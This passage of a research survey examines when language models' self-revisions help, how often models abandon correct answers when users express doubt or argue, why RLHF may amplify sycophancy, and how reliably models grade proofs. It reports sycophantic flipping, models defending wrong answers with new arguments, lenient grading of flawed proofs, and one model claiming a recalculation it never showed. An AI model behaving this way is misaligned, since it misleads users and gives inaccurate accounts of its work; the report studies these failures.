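Revision fixes some answers and breaks others, so it would help to know in advance which ones to revise. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, studied this question using 29 downloadable models. The tasks were GSM8K, yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and questions about whether a causal claim follows from given correlations (Corr2Cause). Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

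Zhang then trained a separate small program, or gate, to decide whether the model should revise its first answer, based on signals such as the model's confidence and whether the answer was in the right format. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the gate raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the gate blocked the entire gain. Even when Zhang's system could choose between the gate, always revising and never revising, it did worse than the first answers in 10 of the 82 cases.

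Zhang treats these results as exploratory, partly because it is unclear from the records whether every gate was tested on questions it hadn't been trained on. A gate also needs questions with known answers. A company may have these for its product, but a person asking a chatbot one question does not.

The rates vary greatly across these studies. The last column of the table shows the highest first-pass accuracy at which the same repair and breakage rates would still improve the score.

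| Model and task | Source | First → revised accuracy | Repair rate | Breakage rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH | Kumar and colleagues | 52.6% → 41.4% | 10% | 30% | 24% |
| The same with SCoRe training | Kumar and colleagues | 60.0% → 64.4% | 15% | 2% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logical formulas | Stav and colleagues | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 100% |
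| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard multiple choice | Stav and colleagues | 35.0% → 34.5% | 20% | 38% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, hard multiple choice | Stav and colleagues | 84.0% → 85.1% | 25% | 3% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | Zhang | 89.3% → 88.2% | 35% | 5% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Zhang | 17.4% → 43.0% | 35% | 19% | 65% |

### Why the findings disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up the revision, including how they word the prompt. "Please correct the error" implies that there is one, and even a neutral request may hint at it. When Huang and colleagues asked Llama 2 to "report any serious problems you find", its GSM8K accuracy fell from 62.0% to 43.5% in one round. When they asked it to verify whether the answer was correct and explain, accuracy fell only to 58.0%. Zhang compared five wordings on BoolQ across 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy,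 the neutral one least. The wordings that pushed hardest for a change led models to change more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

Some of the early successes in self-correction relied on an answer key. Huang and colleagues reproduced them by stopping the revision as soon as the answer was right, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA then rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, whereas without the answer key it fell to 41.8%. The gain amounts to fixing 57% of the errors in two tries. Each question has five options, so random guessing among the untried options would fix 50%. Tools such as search engines and code interpreters also supply outside information, but unlike an answer key, they are available in real use.

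Revision has more room to improve an answer when the first prompt was poor. Huang and colleagues re-examined a writing task on which revision had raised the score from 44% to 67%. The revision prompt had described the task more fully than the original prompt. When the original prompt included the full description, the first answers scored 81.8%, and revision lowered that to 75.1%. In CorrectBench, asking for step-by-step reasoning gave 92.0% on GSM8K, almost the same as the 92.2% from Chain-of-Verification. Better first prompts don't explain the self-correction gains it reports on MATH and GPQA, where step-by-step prompting didn't help.

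In Zhang's study, Llama 3.1 8B improved by more than 25 points on GSM8K, but only 17.4% of its first answers were correct. The same model scored 81.6% on its first answers to GSM8K problems in CorrectBench. If revision fixed wrong answers and broke correct ones at the rates Zhang found, a model starting from 81.6% would lose about 9 points. The real rates would surely be different for a model that was answering properly the first time, but the gain is weak evidence of how well revision works under normal conditions.

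Very low first scores can come from formatting. Suppose a model works out the tile problem correctly but runs out of space before stating "50". A scoring program finds no answer and marks the response wrong. The revision is shorter and states "50", so the program records a repair, although the solution did not change. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) separated such cases from those where both answers were readable. On the 12 combinations of model and task where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, changes in readability affected accuracy more than changes in the answers did. For some models and tasks, rewording the prompts alone turned an apparent loss from revision into an apparent gain.

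To test this further, the three researchers forced a readable final answer from reasoning the models had already written. This removed a median of 71% of the difference between revision's total effect on accuracy and its effect among pairs in which both answers were readable. They also ran five tests on two much larger models, one with 550 billion parameters. Revision appeared to raise accuracy by as much as 27.5 points, but the net change among answers that were readable both times was zero in every test. These tests were small, and four of them had too many unreadable answers to meet the study's own standard. Still, they raise doubts about CorrectBench's GPQA result. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and CorrectBench's first-pass average of 18.6% suggests that something other than reasoning was lowering the score.

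A fair comparison should also account for how many responses each method uses. Huang and colleagues tested a method in which copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers over two rounds. It used nine responses per question and scored 83.0% on GSM8K. Taking the most common answer from nine independent attempts scored 88.2%.

Some models have had training that affects how they revise. SCoRe directly lowered the breakage rate. Models trained to reason before answering already do some checking in their traces, which may leave fewer errors for a second pass to find. In CorrectBench, DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from the reasoning model R1, scored about the same on most tasks after using intrinsic methods. In Zhang's study, Phi-4-reasoning-plus repaired 27 of its 1,319 GSM8K answers and broke 31. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gained about a point on the hard multiple-choice questions. None of these studies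 tested the leading models of late 2026, but if those models start from higher accuracy, then by the formula a routine second pass is worthwhile only if they break very few right answers.

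## What happens when a user challenges an answer

Models sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones even when a user makes a neutral request to recheck. Users often go further and suggest that the answer is wrong. In this report, a challenge is any message that questions an answer, and a model flips when it abandons its first answer after a challenge. Flipping helps when the first answer was wrong, but when it was right, researchers usually attribute the flip to sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm what a user says or implies even when it is false.

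Suppose a model correctly says that a bathroom floor covered by 200 square tiles, each half a foot on a side, measures 50 square feet. A user can express doubt ("Are you sure?"), deny the answer ("You are wrong"), state a false alternative ("I think it's 100"), or argue for one ("Each tile is half a foot, so it covers half a square foot, and 200 of them cover 100"). Doubt and denial add no information about the tiles, so a model that changes its answer after either is reacting to the user's disagreement or using the extra turn to rework the problem.

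Language models' tendency to change their answers when challenged has been well known since 2023. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Laban and colleagues found that year that asking "Are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on average across ten models and seven classification tasks. Sharma and colleagues found that five AI assistants wrongly admitted to mistakes when users pushed back. Those models are now out of date, and a single rate of changed answers combines corrected errors with correct answers that became wrong. More recent studies count the two separately.

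### Doubt and denial

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 math and reasoning questions. They then continued each conversation in separate versions, replying "Are you sure?" in one and "You are wrong!" in another. The percentages below come from their counts.

| Model | First answers right | Doubt: right answers abandoned | Doubt: wrong answers repaired | Denial: right answers abandoned | Denial: wrong answers repaired |
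|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.5% | 6.9% | 14.5% | 71.0% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.5% | 1.2% | 22.6% | 8.3% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5% | 54.1% | 9.0% | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 36.5% | 8.2% | 9.4% | 19.2% | 14.2% |

When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 of its 133 right answers and corrected 6 of its 67 wrong ones, which halved its accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely changed its answers after that question, but it abandoned 93 of 131 right answers when the user flatly said they were wrong. Gemini 3 Pro kept nearly all its right answers in both cases. The rate at which it corrected wrong answers is uncertain because it had only 31 of them.

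The study didn't test what happens when a user neutrally asks for the answer again, so some of these changes might have happened without a challenge. In other cases, the model may have withdrawn its answer without committing to a new one. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama model withdrew a right answer in this way in 8.2% of conversations, and a Qwen model in 1.4%. Saadat and Nemzer sorted second answers only into correct and incorrect, so they would presumably have counted a withdrawal as a flip.

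Automatic grading can distort flip rates much more. A program that looks for the right answer, "Mars", will mark "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" as correct. In the study of withdrawals, replacing such a program with a language-model judge raised the measured rate of giving in by about 18 percentage points for Qwen and 24 for Llama. Saadat and Nemzer avoided this problem by checking answers by hand.

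Models do better after a challenge if they have room to think. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged four small downloadable models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B could use at most 96 tokens to reply, it abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. Across five tests with the longer limit, models abandoned 4% to 20% of their right answers and corrected 34% to 50% of their wrong ones.

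These repair rates probably overstate what a chatbot user would see. Lee had the models choose a letter for their first answer without reasoning, so the challenge gave them their first chance to work through the problem. The result still shows that a test that cuts replies short can make a model look as if it only ever gives in.

### A stated alternative

Users who challenge an answer often criticize it and suggest a different one. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the two. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly, and Tran then continued each conversation in several ways.

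| User's second message | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|
| A request to answer again | 5 of 119 (4%) | 0 of 81 (0%) |
| Criticism alone ("I think that's wrong") | 71 of 119 (60%) | 12 of 81 (15%) |
| A wrong answer, without criticism | 77 of 119 (65%) | 1 of 81 (1%) |
| A wrong answer, with criticism | 30 of 119 (25%) | 0 of 81 (0%) |
| The right answer, without criticism | 10 of 119 (8%) | 57 of 81 (70%) |
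| The right answer, with criticism | 15 of 119 (13%) | 65 of 81 (80%) |

When the user stated an answer, the model mostly switched to it, and adding criticism made little difference. Criticism alone, which didn't point to a better answer, made the model abandon more than half of its right answers but almost never led it to correct a wrong one. Tran's summary that answers almost never change unless the user supplies one is therefore true only of corrections.

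Oddly, a wrong answer did less damage when it came with criticism. That criticism was worded differently from the message without an alternative, so exact phrasing may matter. Most of the losses in the last row are probably grading errors, because a check found that the matching program often scored the same right answer differently in the two turns.

The pattern held for other small models, although they differed in how easily a wrong answer swayed them. When the user criticized their answers and suggested wrong alternatives on 200 trivia questions, Llama-3-8B lost 56 right answers and Phi-4 lost only 8. Phi-4 corrected 50 errors when the user supplied the right answer. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), by contrast, models saw answers from other models, and unanimous wrong answers caused far more harm than unanimous right answers did good. Whether wrong alternatives do more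 harm than right ones do good seems to depend on the model and on whether the alternative comes from a user or from other models.

Better evidence doesn't fully prevent an insistent user from lowering a model's accuracy. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models all the text they needed to answer correctly, then had a user insist on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 points for gpt-oss. Of 468 cases that gpt-oss had answered correctly without the user's suggestion, it adopted the user's answer in 19 and declined to answer in 34. Counting only adopted answers would therefore miss most of the correct answers lost.

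A model can resist one kind of challenge and give in to another. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, to judge whether actions in 240 short moral stories were wrong or acceptable. They compared each conversation with an identical one that lacked the challenge, to exclude changes that would have happened anyway. When the user stated the opposite opinion, the rate at which GPT-5 mini changed its judgment rose by 38.1 points, compared with 4.7 points when the user objected mildly and offered no alternative. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose more after the mild objection (21.7 points) than after the opposite opinion (13.1 points).

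Huang and Zhang ranked ten of the models by how much each kind of challenge changed their answers. The average correlation between the rankings for stated opinions and those for bare objections was −0.01, which means there was essentially no relationship. A company could therefore report that its model resists sycophancy after testing only the kind of challenge the model handles well. The moral stories have no agreed correct answers, so these figures measure how much the models' answers changed, not whether the new answers were wrong.

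### A reasoned counterargument

A wrong argument gives the model something to evaluate, and a careful model could refute it. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tested this on 2,052 MMLU questions:

1. They instructed a model to write an argument of one to ten sentences for a wrong option.
2. In a new conversation, a model answered the question. The researchers kept only the questions it got right.
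3. They showed it the argument, saying that this reasoning supported another choice, and asked again. In some runs they added that the model itself had written the argument in an earlier session.

| Model | Right answers abandoned, anonymous argument | Right answers abandoned, argument credited to the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
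| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

The message contained no insult, doubt or claim to authority, so deference to an angry or confident user can't explain these flips. Longer arguments moved the two smaller Qwen models about ten points more than single sentences did, but made no clear difference to the most stable models.

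When models challenged each other's answers, differences between the challenged models explained 76.7% of the variation in how often they changed their answers, and differences between the models that wrote the arguments explained 12.0%. The rate of changed answers also varied by subject, from 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% in moral disputes. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that a model can check a mathematical answer by deduction, while questions of interpretation leave more room for plausible objections.

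The study didn't test whether a good argument gets a model to correct a wrong answer. Its models also ran with their reasoning modes turned off, as did most of those in Huang and Zhang's experiments. A model that reasons before replying might refute more of the arguments. Because the studies used different models and questions, comparing their flip rates can't reliably show, for example, that expressing doubt changes GPT models' answers more often than presenting an argument does.

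### Why models give in

One proposed cause is the training on human ratings described earlier, which could make agreement more common if raters prefer replies that agree with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out exactly when this happens. In the ideal version of this training, each possible reply ends up with a probability proportional to

(probability before training) × e^(β × reward),

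where β measures how strongly training favors reward over staying close to the original model. Their main theorem states that the change in how often the model agrees with a false claim equals

Cov(A, e^(β × reward)) / E[e^(β × reward)].

Here A is 1 if a reply agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them. The covariance and the average, E, are over the replies the model gave before training. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when e^(β × reward) is higher on average for agreeing replies than for correcting ones. When β is small, this means agreeing replies have the higher average reward.

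Suppose a user wrongly claims that a square tile with half-foot sides covers half a square foot, and the model agrees 20% of the time before training. Training weights each reply's original probability by e^(β × reward), with a reward of 1 for agreeing, 0 for correcting the user, and β equal to 1. The weights are 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 for agreeing and 0.8 for correcting, so the trained model agrees 40% of the time. Doubling β raises this to 65%. If the rewards are swapped and β is still 1, agreement falls to 8%. A model that never agreed before training would not start agreeing, because there would be no agreeing replies to reinforce.

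The reward gap comes from comparisons in which a rater chooses between a reply that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. Under the standard model of such choices, the gap depends on the average log-odds of choosing agreement, so the reward can favor correction even when raters favor agreement in most comparisons. For example, suppose raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine comparisons (log-odds of 0.41) and 1% of the time in a tenth (log-odds of −4.6). The average is about −0.09, so the reward favors correction.

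Shapira and colleagues measured how often the reward favors agreement, using questions to which they had added a user's false belief or doubt. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger batch made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others, as the theory predicts.

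Reward models thus favored the correction more often than not, but training could still increase sycophancy on a large minority of questions. Raters may choose agreeable replies because they seem supportive or because the raters share the user's mistake. Sharma and colleagues had found that raters were more likely to choose replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. These findings don't show how much of the flipping in commercial chatbots comes from ratings, since companies keep their reward models private. The cause also remains in dispute, as the title of *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) suggests. That study tests for sycophancy across the stages of training, which can show whether it appears before preference training begins.

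Another proposed cause is that models give criticism too much weight, whoever it comes from. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then told each model what another model had answered and how accurate that other model was. The other model did not exist, so the researchers could set both.

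Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should become

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%.

In the example, the model should become less confident but keep its answer. When Kumaran and colleagues hid Gemma 3 12B's first answer from it, opposing advice moved its confidence, on average, 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. A shift that large in the example would lower the model's confidence from 80% to about 37%, and it would change its answer. Supporting advice moved Gemma's confidence by about the right amount. A habit of agreeing with users doesn't obviously explain this, because the advice was presented as coming from another model.

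Chatbots can normally see their earlier answers, however, and seeing its answer made Gemma more confident in it. After subtracting that boost, the researchers still found that Gemma gave opposing advice twice as much weight as it should. The two biases nearly cancelled out, leaving Gemma slightly too confident in its first answer. Giving criticism too much weight may contribute to flipping in ordinary chats, but this experiment doesn't suggest that it would cause excessive flipping by itself.

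### When a model defends a wrong answer

The boost from seeing an earlier answer suggests that a model can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping a wrong answer and giving the user new reasons to believe it. If the user asks whether it is sure about 100 square feet, the model might reply, "Yes. Two of these tiles placed side by side span a full foot, so two tiles make one square foot, and 200 tiles make 100." This is wrong because two tiles side by side are only half a foot deep, but the argument is new and easy to picture, so it may convince a user who doubted the original step.

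Models can easily write convincing arguments for wrong answers. When Nikeghbal and colleagues instructed GPT-5.1 to argue for wrong options, it refused 0.1% of the time. For each question, they also selected the argument for a wrong option that fooled the most models. GPT-5.1 wrote 24.4% of these, more than any other model. Because the models were instructed to write these arguments, the study doesn't show how often a model invents one to defend its own mistake.

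Challenging a wrong answer often fails to correct it. In Saadat and Nemzer's study, between 77% and 91% of wrong answers were still wrong after the follow-up "Are you sure?", though some may have changed to a different wrong answer. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) reports both unchanged and new wrong answers. With repeated questioning, one model kept the same wrong answer in 43.5% to 51.2% of cases. Another follow-up strategy led to a new wrong answer in 78.9% of cases where the question was answerable and the earlier answer was wrong.

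Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two numbers was even, a task chosen to be easy enough for perfect accuracy, and inserted the wrong answer into the conversation as if the model had given it. Averaged over trials with supporting advice, opposing advice and no advice, the model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and kept it the rest of the time.

A written calculation can make a wrong answer even harder to correct. Huang and Zhang gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an arithmetic problem along with a calculation, presented as its own, that contained one error. Objections that named no alternative answer dislodged the wrong answer 29 and 41 percentage points less often than when it appeared without the calculation, though Sonnet still corrected the error in 57% and 38% of its replies to these objections. This effect didn't appear reliably on new problems or with Claude Haiku 4.5, so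 it may depend on the conditions. Still, most chatbot answers come with worked steps, and the model sees those steps again when it judges a challenge.

### What the reply tells the user

A user who challenges an answer wants to know whether it was right. Suppose that 80% of a model's first answers are right, and that when challenged it changes 20% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 challenged answers, the model would change 160 right ones and 60 wrong ones, and keep 640 right ones and 140 wrong ones.

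| | Model flips | Model keeps its answer |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 160 | 640 |
| First answer wrong | 60 | 140 |

If the model changes its answer when challenged, the chance that its first answer was right is 160 / 220, or 73%. If it keeps its answer, the chance is 640 / 780, or 82%. The chance was 80% before the challenge, so the user learns very little from either response. The new answer is right in at most 60 of the 220 cases where the model changes its answer, or 27%, so a user who accepts it usually gives up a right answer.

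In general, if p is the share of first answers that are right, b the share of right answers that the model abandons, and f the share of wrong answers that it abandons, then

probability that the first answer was right, given a flip = pb / [pb + (1 − p)f].

If b and f are equal, the result is p, and the flip carries no information. This can happen with a model that almost never changes its answer when challenged, or with one that almost always does.

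Saadat and Nemzer's counts allow the same calculation with measured rates, but they give only a range, because Saadat and Nemzer report how many wrong answers became right and not how many changed to a different wrong answer. The upper figure for each flip below assumes that no answers changed to a different wrong one, and the lower figure assumes that every answer that wasn't corrected did.

| After "Are you sure?" | First answer right, before the challenge | First answer right, given a flip | First answer right, given no flip |
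|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.5% | 12–47% | at least 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.5% | 6–22% | at least 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5% | 52–92% | at least 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 36.5% | 5–33% | at least 37% |

When Gemini changed its answer after a challenge, the change was good evidence that its first answer had been wrong, although this finding rests on only nine changes to or from a right answer. When GPT-5.2 changed its answer, the first answer was more likely right than wrong, and the change may even have been evidence that it was right. The same apology from two chatbots can therefore mean opposite things, and users rarely know how often their model abandons right and wrong answers to the kind of question they asked.

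Choosing between the old answer and the new one doesn't require the missing count. The new answer is more likely to be right only if the challenge corrects more answers than it makes wrong. Unprompted revision raises accuracy under the same condition. When GPT-5.2 changed its answer after a challenge that expressed doubt, the first answer was right 72 times and the new one 6 times. For Gemini, the counts were 2 and 7. Claude's were 9 and 10 after doubt, but 93 and 11 after a flat denial.

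Even for one model, whether it is better to keep the old answer or take the new one can depend on the length of the reply. At the rates Lee measured for Qwen3-4B, short replies to 1,000 MMLU questions would produce about 55 changes from a right answer to a wrong one and 42 from wrong to right. Long replies would produce about 90 changes from right to wrong and 147 from wrong to right. A user would therefore do better to keep the old answer when replies are short and take the new one when they are long.

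Users can also check whether a flip comes with a calculation they can follow. Such a flip deserves more weight than one that consists of an apology. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems, an objection or opposing opinion often led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write out the calculation again. It did so in 70–91% of replies to four of the six polite challenges, compared with 15% without a challenge, and 85–94% of those recalculations ended on the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, flipped 98% of the time when its reply to a stated opinion showed no work. In one conversation, it announced a recalculation, showed none, and gave a new wrong value.

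A model that apologizes may not have changed its answer. OLMo-2, one of the models in Lee's study, often began its reply by conceding to the user but then kept its correct answer.

### More informative questions

A more useful challenge gives the model a specific task and doesn't reveal which answer the user expects. For the tile problem, a user could ask, "How many six-inch tiles fit in one square foot?" A quick drawing shows that the answer is four, which is the fact needed to get 50. The user can therefore catch a wrong answer, such as two, even if the model sounds confident.

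The evidence for asking for a particular intermediate result is encouraging but indirect. Models in Lee's tests repaired far more errors when they had room to reason, and Sonnet's written recalculations were usually right, but the researchers used only general challenges in both cases. A vague instruction to reason may not be enough. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* found that asking models to think step by step, or to reflect before revising, didn't reliably prevent harmful changes while preserving helpful ones. Telling Qwen3-4B in advance not to change its answer without a reason also made little difference. In Lee's test with short replies, the model abandoned 7.3% of right answers with that instruction and 7.9% without it.

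If the user has another answer in mind, it is better to show the model both answers and ask it to compare them. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models were more likely to endorse a user's counterargument when it came as a follow-up than when they saw both responses at once. Casual criticism also swayed the models more than a formal critique, even when the casual criticism gave no justification. A user could paste both solutions into a new chat without saying who wrote them. Nikeghbal and colleagues' results support leaving out the source, because all seven models changed their answers more often when an argument was credited to the model itself. Phrasing a doubt as a question instead of an assertion may also help. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites work by Dubois and colleagues in which this rewording substantially changed measured sycophancy.

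A user can also ask the original question again in a new chat, which contains neither the model's first answer nor the user's doubt. Kumaran and colleagues' experiment gives some support for this. When Gemma was not shown its first answer and received no advice, it changed its answer more often the less confident it had been, and its confidence was a fairly good guide to accuracy. A different answer in a new chat is therefore a reason for suspicion. When its first answer was shown, again without advice, Gemma never changed it, so repeating the question in the same chat would have revealed nothing.

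A matching answer from a fresh chat is weaker evidence. Tran took the 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B had got wrong twice and asked them again in a fresh chat, and the model got none right. Tran had turned off the randomness in the model's choice of words, which makes a repeated answer likely, so an ordinary chatbot might vary more. But a model that misreads a problem may misread it the same way in every new chat, so its answers would agree and still be wrong.

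## Checks that do not rely on the explanation

A fresh chat can repeat the same mistake, so users need a check that would fail if the answer were wrong, however good the explanation sounded.

In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a result that anyone can check this way. He had used Anthropic's model Claude Fable to look for a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns mappings that use polynomials to move each point of space to a new one. A mapping's Jacobian determinant measures how it stretches volume near a point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the mapping is reversible, so it never sends two points to the same place. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces Alpöge's post, which sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

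- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

At the point (1, −1, 5), 1 + xy is zero, so the first coordinate of the output is 0. The second is −1 + 0 + 3 = 2, and the third is 2 + 3 − 5 = 0. The point (0, 2, −16) also maps to (0, 2, 0), so the mapping isn't reversible. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* gives the Jacobian determinant as −2 everywhere, which algebra software can confirm. The Jacobian conjecture is therefore false in three dimensions, and a reader can establish this without knowing how Fable found the formula.

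### How much a passed check is worth

Suppose a check passes right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability e. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the answer is right after a pass = odds before × (a / e).

If a model is right 80% of the time, the odds that a given answer is right are 4 to 1. If a check passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a pass raises those odds to 36 to 1, or a 97% chance. Judging an answer by how its reasoning reads is a much weaker test. Palod and colleagues' readers, after seeing a trace, accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, so their acceptance multiplied the odds by only 1.4. A more persuasive explanation would also lead such readers to accept more wrong answers, but it would not change the share of wrong answers that passes an independent check.

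The table runs roughly from the checks that require the most trust to those that require the least.

| Check | What the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|
| Ask the same model again | That its errors vary between attempts |
| Have another model grade the answer | That the grader notices the errors and isn't swayed by style |
| Have a model restate and check each step separately | The restatement, and the verdict on each step |
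| Open the cited source | The source, and the reader's understanding of it |
| Run the code or redo the calculation | That the tests or numbers cover the question |
| Check a formal proof by computer | The checking software, and the formal version of the claim |
| Put the answer back into the problem | The reader's own arithmetic and reading of the problem |

### When several attempts agree

If a model answers a question several times in separate chats, its most common answer is often better than a single one, as Huang and colleagues found when they tested GPT-3.5.

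The gain depends on the errors differing between attempts. If a model is right 70% of the time on every question and its attempts are independent, a majority of five attempts will be right 84% of the time. If it instead always solves 70% of the questions and always misreads the other 30% in the same way, all five attempts will agree on every question, and the majority will still be right only 70% of the time. Agreement is then as common among wrong answers as among right ones, so a / e is 1 and agreement doesn't help the reader tell which answers are right.

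A user seldom knows which of these cases applies. In the economic theory project described earlier, two of Koren's runs produced the same unusual formula without access to each other's work. Koren is more confident in the formula because of this. The agreement is some evidence, but Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the proofs in both runs and could have made the same mistaken assumption in each.

### Other models as graders

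A different model may not share the first one's errors, especially if it is told to look for them. In one of Koren's runs, Claude proposed results and OpenAI's Codex tried to refute them, while numerical simulations tested some of them. This exposed three false claims, including one that a system of payments would balance its budget. Koren holds that verification must come from a source that the prover can't satisfy by agreement. A second model meets this condition only partly, because a convincing proof may persuade it too.

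In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (October 2026) measured how well models grade proofs with planted errors. They started with correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, each marked from 0 to 7. For each test case, they chose a target grade and put errors in the parts of the proof that earned the points to be deducted. Most of the errors were logical gaps. Others were misapplied theorems, wrong constructions, calculation slips and incomplete justifications. Two experts graded each of the 48 resulting proofs.

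The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Larger disagreements count disproportionately more, so a grade four points off counts 16 times as much as a grade one point off. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. All 14 models tested on these proofs scored below 0.70 against the experts, even when given a correct solution and the marking scheme. Without those aids, the best score was 0.53. A chatbot user who asks a second model to check a new proof has neither aid to give it.

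The detailed results for four models, which had both aids, also show what repeated grading achieves.

| Grader | Agreement, one attempt | Agreement, majority of 16 | Average excess points, one attempt | Average excess points, majority of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.59 | 0.64 | −0.69 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | 0.30 | 1.73 | 1.81 |
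| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 2.24 | 2.15 |

Three of the four models graded too generously, and Kimi gave over two points too many out of seven. Sixteen attempts barely changed this, as would be expected if a grader misses the same flaw each time. The researchers had also reduced the randomness in the models' word choice, so more varied attempts might have helped more.

Ospanov and colleagues got better results by making the grader consider alternative grades. A model writes a case for each grade from 0 to 7, then judges how fair each case is, making more attempts for the grades that look promising or uncertain. Gemini's agreement with the experts rose to 0.63 and Qwen's to 0.57. The method needs a correct solution to compare against, so it can't check the proof of a new theorem.

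#### Proofs that look rigorous

The errors in that study were deliberate, but *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) used errors that models had made themselves. Five models wrote proofs for 272 university-level problems. Forty-eight people with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours grading them, and seven models then graded the same proofs. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, where a pass meant that any remaining faults were minor.

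The first column of figures below is the misjudgment rate. The other two follow from it and the pass rates Gonzalez and colleagues report.

| Grader | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs passed | Flawed share of passed proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% | 91% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 88% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% | 98% | 27% |

About 32% of all the proofs were flawed, so keeping only those that GPT-5.2 Pro passed would cut that share roughly in half. A pass from GPT-5.2 Pro multiplies the odds that a proof is sound by 2.4, compared with 1.3 for a pass from Llama. Llama's pass is no more informative than acceptance by Palod and colleagues' readers, though those readers had a different task.

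The model graders' leniency was partly linked to how a proof looked. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max tended to give higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, although the correlations were weak, at about 0.16 and 0.17. GPT-5.2 Pro did not. In one problem about graphs (networks of points and links), the solvers assumed that the graph was finite so that their argument would end, but the problem didn't allow that assumption. Human graders took off half to three quarters of the marks for errors like this, while the model graders often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure. Koren, citing the study, writes that some graders gave near-perfect scores to demonstrably false derivations.

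Stricter instructions made little difference. When GPT-5.2 Pro used a rubric that penalized unproved advanced theorems, the correlation between its scores and the experts' fell from 0.69 to 0.67. Models that solve problems well can still grade solutions poorly. Barkallah and colleagues cite a finding that Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was only 50% accurate when grading Olympiad proofs. These graders all predate the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

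### Pseudo-formalization

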